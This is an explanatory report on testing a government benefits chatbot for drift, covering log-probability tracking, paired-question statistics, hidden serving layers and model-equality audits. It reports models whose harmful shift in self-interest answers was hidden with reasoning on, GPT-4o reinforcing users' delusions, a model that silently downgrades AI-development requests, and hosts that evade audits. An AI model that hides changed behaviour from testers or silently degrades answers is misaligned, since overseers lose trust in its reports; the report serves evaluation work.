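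The strongest evidence against the claim is that the effect returned when Liu ran the same named snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, on 27 June. Carry-over was again strong, averaging 1.254 in one set of five runs. A permanent change to the snapshot would have affected the DMXAPI runs too. Liu describes a DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official API, but states in the limitations that nobody attempted an official replication.

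A failure in the proxy or in Liu's own software therefore seems more likely than a silent update, though the published record isn't enough to settle the question. Continuous measurements of OpenAI's own endpoint during May and June 2026 might have settled it. Researchers tracked that endpoint this way from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Their result doesn't cover 2026, but it shows that the check is practical.

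### Detecting that an endpoint has changed

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to track changes to models served through APIs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually between 5 and 20 of them. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these numbers a little, even on a prompt unrelated to the change.

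It isn't enough to check whether the numbers are identical, because they fluctuate even when the model is the same. A request may run on a different chip, or alongside different requests from other customers. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of reply, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this N times in each of two periods.
2. For each token i, calculate its average log probability in the first period, a_i, and in the second, b_i. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
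3. Calculate the average gap over all n tokens seen: S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.
4. Pool all 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that only two tokens appear. One token's average moves from −0.22 to −0.52 and the other's from −1.80 to −1.20, so S = (0.30 + 0.60)/2 = 0.45. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.45, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation. The shuffling in steps 4 and 5 is a permutation test. It needs no assumption about how the fluctuations are distributed, because it uses the replies to measure how large a gap arises when the labels "before" and "after" are assigned at random.

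To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Each method's score was how often comparing the original with an altered model gave a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeating 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing samples of longer replies scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer replies. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and produces much smaller differences to detect.

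The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They set a strict threshold for an alarm, partly to avoid false alarms on noisy endpoints: S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 providers. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

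Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these were real changes to a model. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case only the text of the tokens changed, not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The high threshold must also have missed some small changes, so 37 could be too high or too low.

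The method has other limits. It can't distinguish new weights from new server software, and an alarm doesn't show whether answers got worse. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the reply. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts give the same first token every time, but these prompts alternate between two, and a tiny change in the weights can change which one is favoured. A tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produced different replies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. Later checks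 only need to resend the kept prompts, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that relies on replies alone.

### Measuring whether behaviour has changed

An alarm should lead to a second test, on behaviour that matters to the user. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, bases the design of such a test on how laboratories check a scale. Before trusting the scale, a laboratory weighs the same object twice, weighs objects of known mass, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan applies equivalent checks to measurements of a model's tendencies, such as whether it declines resources or powers that a task doesn't require.

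A null test is the equivalent of weighing an object twice. The same model answers all the questions in two separate rounds, so the true difference is zero and any difference between the rounds is noise. Across 40 versions and settings of two small open models, the gap on the self-interest questions was typically about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had run a similar test with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers differed on 27% of questions between the March and June versions, but on only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so most of the 27% was real change.

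Where the weights are known, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful, which Kaplan calls the dose. The comparison model was fine-tuned in the same way, but only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

When a test finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. A reader can use a bound such as "within 3 points either way", but "no significant change" could describe the result of a precise test or a very imprecise one.

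The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, show why the record should include the settings. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
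| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

At the 75% dose, a tester who ran the model with reasoning on would have reported no detectable change and a bound of about 3 points, both correct for that setting. With the same weights and reasoning off, the model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. Measurements of its internal activations had also moved about 70% of the way to those of the fully harmful version.

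In Kaplan's experiments, a few hundred tokens of reasoning, often cut off midway, hid most of the shift at that dose. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of it, but less reliably. The reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers, so the model wasn't reasoning its way to a bad answer and then covering it up. The experiments don't fully explain why reasoning hides the shift. One possibility is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Another is that reasoning brings back the effect of the original safety training.

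The finding shows that a retest in one setting can't rule out a shift in another. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money, and if the agency's supplier did that in July, a September test with reasoning on could miss the effect. The finding comes from two models with 8 or 9 billion weights and from changes that Kaplan made deliberately, so it doesn't show how often a provider's update hides a shift in this way.

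A single overall score can also hide a shift. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the fully harmful version was 2.6 points worse across seven tendencies combined, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points.

### How large a drop the agency could detect

The agency's questions about benefits are simpler, but the same arithmetic applies. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80%. With 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest detectable change is about 2.8 standard errors.

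Suppose the agency asks 300 new questions in September and treats all the answers in both rounds as independent. If accuracy has fallen from 88% to 80%:

- standard error of the difference = √(0.88 × 0.12/300 + 0.80 × 0.20/300) ≈ 3.0 points
- smallest detectable drop = 2.8 × 3.0 ≈ 8 points

A real fall from 88% to 84% would produce a statistically significant result only about 29% of the time. To detect it with 80% power, the agency would need about 1,180 questions in each round (2.8² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.84 × 0.16)/0.04²).

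It can do much better by asking the same questions both times. With two different sets, part of the gap between the scores is sampling error. With one set, the agency can ignore every question on which the result stayed the same and look only at those that changed. Let b be the share of questions that went from right to wrong and c the share that went from wrong to right. The drop is b − c, and its standard error is:

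√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

What matters is how many results change in total. If the September answers were unrelated to the March ones, about 24% would change between right and wrong, and pairing would gain nothing. When fewer change, the agency needs fewer questions to detect a fall from 88% to 84%:

| Design | Questions needed in each round |
|---|---|
| New questions in September | about 1,180 |
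| Same questions, 7% get worse and 3% get better | about 480 |
| Same questions, 5% get worse and 1% get better | about 290 |

These rates of change are plausible. On questions from a US medical exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the two snapshots, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 1,160 questions per round if the two rounds used different questions, but at most about 530 if they used the same ones.

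The agency's own design is weaker than these figures suggest, because its 300 questions are 50 base questions in six wordings each. Kaplan also used six wordings per question and found that the overlap between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At worst, the agency's 300 paired answers would give as much information as 100 independent ones. If 10% of results changed, the smallest drop it could detect would then be about 9 points, compared with 5 if all 300 were independent. Adding base questions would help much more than adding wordings.

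The agency should also run a null test in March by asking every question twice. It can't leave this until September if the alias may point to a different model by then. It should keep every reply so that, if the judge model changes before September, the new judge can mark the March replies as well. As Kaplan argues, any bias that affects both rounds equally will cancel out in the comparison.

None of this helps much with the dangerous answers. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

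### When to retest, and how long a result lasts

Some events should prompt a retest whatever the calendar says:

- The provider announces a new model behind an alias, or a retirement date for a snapshot. The agency should put the same questions to the old and new versions while both are available.
- The agency or its supplier changes the system prompt, reasoning setting, filters or tools. The retest should use the new setting, through the live product.
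- Benefit rules or the connected database change. The agency should first correct its reference answers, then repeat the questions on the affected benefits.
- A cheap monitor such as log-probability tracking raises an alarm. The full set of questions can then show whether the advice has changed.
- Users or staff report a kind of problem that the test doesn't cover. This calls for new questions, because repeating the old ones could produce another good score.

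Regular retesting is still worthwhile, since some changes will trigger none of these, but the evidence for any particular interval is poor. Liu recommends monthly checks based on the doubtful GPT-4o case. Kaplan cites a study that found that ChatGPT-5's behaviour reversed within two months while its API name stayed the same.

The log-probability data give a rough idea of how often endpoints change. The 37 suspected changes work out at 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at a steady rate, an average endpoint would have about a one in three chance of changing at least once between March and September. Rates varied widely between providers, however. Fireworks AI had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while none were detected at OpenAI in almost seven endpoint-years of tracking.

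Those figures describe how often something changes, but the agency wants to know how often its advice gets worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow many endpoints for a year or more, ask the same realistic questions after every alarm and at random times in between, and obtain from providers a dated record of what they changed. The random checks would show how much harm happens without an alarm. Cost has been one obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. With a monitor that costs a few cents a year, researchers could save the expensive questions for the days when they are most likely to find a problem, but only providers can supply the dated records.

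## Routing, system prompts and other layers the tester cannot see

The agency's test and its website could give different answers on the same afternoon, even without an update to the model. Each request passes through several pieces of software and hardware before a reply comes back, and requests from a tester's script may take a different path from those sent through a claimant's browser. Much of what happens along the way leaves no trace in the reply.

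### The path of one request

Suppose a tester asks, through a reseller, whether someone can keep their housing benefit after starting a part-time job. The request may meet eight layers, though the order varies and not every provider has them all:

1. A reseller, such as OpenRouter, forwards the request to a company that runs the model. It can drop or alter a setting on the way. The tester can often see which company received the request, but not the exact request that arrived.
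2. The host is the company whose machines run the model. The tester usually knows its name but little about its software.
3. A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the question, the reply or both. The tester sees a refusal, but can't tell an answer that passed the filter from one that no filter checked.
4. A router chooses which model, or which group of servers, will answer. The response may name a model, and the tester has to take the name on trust.
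5. In an API test the tester usually writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. In a consumer product the provider writes it and may keep it private.
6. The host may have compressed the weights by storing each number less precisely, for example in 8 or 4 bits rather than 16. This is called quantization, and it saves memory and money. The tester can't see it unless the host discloses it.
7. The host processes requests from several customers together, in a batch, which can make replies to the same question vary. The tester sees the variation but not the batch.
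8. An output limit ends the reply after a set number of tokens. This is the easiest layer to spot, because the reply stops mid-sentence or comes with a code that gives the reason.

Benchmark testers often remove some of these layers on purpose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, uses an empty system prompt for every model. That makes the models easier to compare, but the scores leave out the effect of any instructions a consumer product adds.

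### The same model through an API and a chat window

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the route can matter when testing how ChatGPT responds to someone sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played the user, using 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes the building's lifts are responding to their thoughts.

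The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through both the API and the chat interface, in a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the chat interface, research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT's website. For the API, software sent the messages through OpenRouter to two endpoints that OpenAI offers for evaluating the models used in ChatGPT.

Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushing back, de-escalating, redirecting and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per reply.

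| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help alone | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, and referred users to help about a fortieth as often. If the two sets of conversations are treated as independent, the gap in harmful behaviour is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The factor of 40 is much less exact, because the API figure rests on a handful of referrals in 280 replies and the chat figure has a standard error of 0.37. For GPT-5, the differences go in the opposite direction, and all three are small enough to be due to chance.

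The two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours), but the main pattern was the same when GPT-5 did the grading.

The route used for testing can change how models compare, as well as their individual scores. GPT-5 was less harmful than GPT-4o through both the API and the chat window, so a buyer who cared about harmful behaviour would have made the same choice either way. On referral to help, GPT-5 was far ahead through the API but practically level with GPT-4o in the chat window, so the layers clearly didn't change both products' scores by similar amounts.

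Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the gap. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this router acts on API requests. Sending some of the GPT-4o chats to GPT-5 would shift the results in the observed direction. A different system prompt or filter could have the same effect, and OpenRouter was an extra layer on the API side only. The gap narrowed as the conversations went on and had nearly disappeared after turn 15, so a test of five-turn conversations would probably have found a larger difference.

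Kirgis and colleagues also report a reversal on a single endpoint. In mid-August 2025, Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted, recorded roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour from GPT-5. In their own API runs in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. They write that the version had not changed, but the endpoint was gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. The reversal is therefore better evidence of version drift than of a hidden layer.

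The grading differed slightly between the two months. GPT-5 was the judge both times, and the comparison covers only the 14 opening messages that both sets share, but Spiral-Bench scored nine behaviours, including claims of consciousness, and the later study scored eight. This difference probably can't explain the reversal, because the results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two months. The size of the reversal does depend on the judge. The human graders put helpful behaviour in October at 2.6 times harmful behaviour, well short of ten times.

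### A dispute over election answers

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a public argument over the choice of route before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

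An Anthropic spokesperson objected that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because part of the research had used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had separately tested Claude through the API and the web interface and found the answers comparable.

The strength of that reply depends on the size of the comparison. If it used 100 questions on each route, with an error rate of about one in three, the 95% interval on the difference would be about ±13 points, and the routes could easily look comparable despite a real gap of 10 points. Anthropic's objection is just as hard to assess, because "may not have been active" leaves open whether any safeguard was missing and whether it would have corrected the answers. Anthropic is much better placed than the nonprofit to find out.

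Before the 2024 primaries, election officials and researchers queried five models through their APIs and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) noted that people do not use chatbots in exactly this way. A better design would put each question to both the API and the public chatbot on the same day, and have someone rate the answers without knowing which source they came from.

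### Changed instructions and substituted models

A provider can change a product's behaviour in minutes by editing its system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts there, and it began publishing its system prompts. By xAI's account, the model's weights had not changed. A tester who queried the model through the API with a different prompt would probably have noticed nothing. Publishing the prompts helps, but outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

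Providers also send some requests to a different model. Automated checks run on every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier Fallback & Billing*). They block requests about offensive hacking techniques and about laboratory methods or molecular mechanisms in biology, as well as attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. When a biology filter fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Similarly, under the policy in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that the company's systems mistake for dangerous hacking may go to GPT-5.2.

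A model switch can affect far more of a test than the flagged question. In Claude's chat product, a conversation that has switched from Fable 5 to Opus stays on Opus until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's help pages. If a filter is triggered at turn 3 of a 20-turn test, a different model may answer all the remaining turns. Opus 5 also has fallbacks, but users can turn off automatic switching for its conversations, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

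The same question can get a different result in an API test. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets the tester name a fallback model. If the tester names none, a blocked request ends in a refusal. A member of the public may therefore get an answer from Opus where the test recorded a refusal. That refusal would count as a wrong answer in a test of knowledge and as a safe one in a test of dangerous abilities.

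Results can also depend on the tester's account. OpenAI runs extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests, and whether a user sees a warning depends partly on the account's recent activity. Testers of dangerous abilities send hundreds of suspicious questions in a row, so they may get different treatment from a user who sends one.

These substitutions have already interfered with outside tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 after its release, because it refused some prompts and passed others to the older Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%, so a score recorded there under Fable 5's name would have been at least partly a score for Opus 4.8.

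According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed another kind of substitution in a passage of the 319-page system card for Fable 5, which said that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. After a backlash from researchers in June 2026, Anthropic promised more transparency. Testers can learn from a general disclosure that some answers may come from another model, but to interpret a score they also need to know which answers did.

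### One open model on fifteen hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, so a tester can compare one model's results across hosts. In a comparison described in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, researchers ran several open models four times per host on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. If a question returned an error, they retried it up to three times before counting it as a failure. On a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst.

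Most of the causes Epoch AI identified were mundane. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished replies, or cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. The scoring rule counted missing answers as wrong, so a host that answered half the questions and got 80% of those right would score 40%, as if it were serving a much weaker model. Epoch AI doesn't use this rule for the scores it normally publishes. But a user would still experience a missing answer as a failure, so a tester should report the share of requests that failed alongside the accuracy of the answers that arrived.

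Results depended on the reseller as well as the host. Fireworks was among the best hosts when the researchers used its own API, but through OpenRouter it produced rate-limit errors and cut-off replies. Amazon's hosting service didn't receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning. A tester who had asked for high reasoning would have seen a normal-looking score for the wrong setting.

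Newer models fared worse than established ones. Hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than the older Qwen3, which fits a pattern of bugs that hosts fix in the weeks after a release. Just after a release, when interest in test results is highest, a new model may therefore rank below an old one only because its hosts haven't yet fixed their software.

On tests of agents, the scaffold had the largest effect. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and randomness settings, a spread that could be chance on 198 questions. Testers can see all of a scaffold they build themselves, but the one inside a commercial product is usually hidden. A published score may also come with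 too little detail for readers to reconstruct the scaffold used in the test.

The company Artificial Analysis now compares hosts regularly. Under its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, it runs its own copy of a model with the developer's recommended settings and gives the same tests to each host. It reports each host's score as a percentage of the copy's score, with a 95% confidence interval. The three tests cover tool use, hard reasoning and finding information in long documents. The pattern of losses is a clue to the cause, since a host that shortens long inputs should lose most on the long-document test. The company dates its results and describes them as snapshots because hosts can change their settings at any time.

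### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A benchmark can miss a substitution if both models happen to score about the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the replies themselves. Theirs is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two collections of data could plausibly have come from the same source. For an open model it works like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. For each one, collect 10 replies from the host and 10 from a reference copy, which is the published model running on a machine the tester controls. Use the same settings for both, with randomness switched on.
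2. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs. The more positions at which two replies have the same character, the more similar they are.
3. Calculate D = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the host's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).
4. Use a permutation test, as in log-probability tracking, to see how often chance alone would produce a D this large.

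If both groups come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 within the reference replies, 0.46 within the host's replies and 0.38 between the groups. Then D = 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10. The host's replies resemble each other more than they resemble the reference replies, perhaps because the host uses less randomness than the tester asked for.

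In trials with known changes, such as compressed weights or a hidden statistical watermark in the text, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with two reference copies, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and flagged the 11 that differed from both. Every Perplexity endpoint failed every test, while those of Deepinfra, Together and Microsoft's Azure passed all of theirs. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar.

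Only two of the nine companies had disclosed techniques that would alter the output. Fireworks reused stored answers, and Together used compression. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together and that nobody shared the results with any of the companies before publication.

A dishonest host could recognise repeated, unusual prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending 100 ordinary user questions once each. For every question, they also generate 100 replies from the reference copy. They use that copy to score how predictable the wording of each of the 101 replies is, then note where the host's reply ranks. If the models are the same, the host's reply is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over the 100 questions. A cluster near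 one end is evidence that the models differ.

To measure this test's power, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a simulated host sent to an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so an average of about 0.05 means it detects nothing. The averages were between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safety training, between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit compression, and 0.049 for 8-bit compression of two of the three models. A tester who finds no difference therefore can't rule out mild compression.

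Substitution is even harder to detect when a host swaps the model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied the test that Gao and colleagues had developed to a simulated host that mixed a Llama model with a compressed 8-bit version. When 20% of requests went to the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. With the smaller model they tried, it rarely worked even at 100%. Simpler checks also failed. Classifiers trained to distinguish the original model's text from the compressed model's were right about half the time, and models asked to identify themselves didn't reliably report their own size or precision.

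A positive result shows that two sources of text differ, but not why. On one host, the test from Gao and colleagues flagged Mistral-7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in fewer than one in five. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the detection rate of Gao's test fell from 100% to about 21%. Before that, a tester could easily have taken the result as proof that the host had swapped the model.

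A difference also does not show that the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between how much two endpoints' replies differed and how much their accuracy differed. Cai and colleagues found that compression often made little difference to benchmark scores. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% after compression to 8 bits.

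For closed models such as Claude or GPT, an outsider has no reference copy, so they can't test whether an endpoint serves the genuine model. They can still compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones, as log-probability tracking does, or compare replies from two routes. The agency could run the test from Gao and colleagues on replies from its website and from the API. It would very likely find a difference, because the website has its own system prompt. To learn whether the difference matters, the agency would have to mark both sets of answers.

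### What deeper access would settle

The provider's records could resolve several of these uncertainties by showing which model and server handled a request, what system prompt came before it, whether a filter fired, how precisely the host stored the weights and why the reply ended. They might have shown whether OpenAI's router caused the difference that Kirgis and colleagues measured, or which safeguards were active when the nonprofit asked Claude about voting. People who blame limited access for much of the uncertainty in test results are right on these points.

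Access to the model's weights would have settled neither case, because the weights on their own include no system prompt, filter or router.

Records also can't reveal a fault that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, the first sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

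A test of 300 questions would almost certainly have missed the fault in its early weeks. At a rate of 0.8%, between two and three requests would have gone to the wrong servers on average. Even if all of them had produced wrong answers, the score would have dropped by less than one point. The rate of misrouting also depended on the route. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

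Another bug made the step that picks the most likely next tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic had full access to all of this, and its evaluations still "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". The company attributes this partly to noisy evaluations and partly to Claude's often recovering from isolated mistakes, so that final scores barely moved. It says privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and staff didn't connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. User complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared. It has since promised to run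 quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, which outsiders can't easily check.

The episode supports monitoring as much as it supports access, though complaints are a better alarm for broken code than for bad benefits advice.

Even with an accurate record of the settings, a tester may not be able to predict their effect and still has to measure it. Willison observes that knowing how far a host has compressed a model doesn't seem to be enough to tell how well it will perform, partly because hosts also differ in how they handle tool calls.

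To catch hosts that lie about which model they run, Cai and colleagues suggest using a protected area, available on some recent chips, that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test with an 8-billion-weight model and 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced text output per second by less than 3%. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and hosts have to agree to take part. Certification also wouldn't catch a bug in the approved software.

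The agency would probably find a short record of each request more useful than access to the model's weights. It could put its 300 questions to the live website and the API on the same days, then ask the supplier which model produced each reply, which version of the system prompt was used, which filters were triggered, if any, and why the reply ended. These records might explain differences between the website's answers and the API's. If both gave the same wrong answer, the agency would at least know that the API test had been a fair guide to that question.

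## Results that do not transfer to other tasks, settings and languages

Even if the agency confirms that its website and the API give the same answers to its 300 questions, it still knows little about how the chatbot answers other questions. The chatbot may do worse when a claimant asks about a benefit that the test left out, tells a muddled story over ten messages, or writes in Spanish. Researchers have measured several such gaps by keeping the model the same and changing the task, the user or the software around it.

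### Different skills under one name

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. All four benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the spread by rating how much of each ability a question demands, on scales from 0 to 5 and above.

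A typical GSM8K problem requires level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning. OlymMATH Hard problems are around level 4, and some reach 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model does slightly worse on it because the questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether 20 common benchmarks measure what their creators say they measure. A benchmark had to include a wide range of difficulty on the abilities it was meant to test (an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and make low demands on all other abilities (an average below 2). None of the 20 met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions mostly differ in how much attention and scanning they need, so a model could get one wrong because it missed a number in the patient's notes.

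The agency's 88% is also an average over different skills. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of simple look-ups right, such as the current rate of a benefit, and 60% of questions that combine several facts, such as a partner's income, some savings and a recent move. If 80% of the test questions are look-ups, the average is 88%. If only half the questions on the website are look-ups, accuracy there will be 77.5%, even though the chatbot is just as accurate on each type of question. The agency can correct for this by scoring each type of question separately and weighting the scores by the mix it sees on the website.

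### The same models with members of the public

Reweighting doesn't help if the people asking the questions change the result. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study of this with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

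The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model simulated the patient.

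| | Model alone | Model with a simulated patient | Model with a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at judging the level of care needed, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

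The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. When the models had the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, but participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

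Two cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. In the second, each additional point of accuracy with simulated patients corresponded to an increase of 0.20 to 0.33 points in human accuracy on the level of care, depending on the model, compared with one point if the simulation had been a perfect stand-in. On naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human accuracy.

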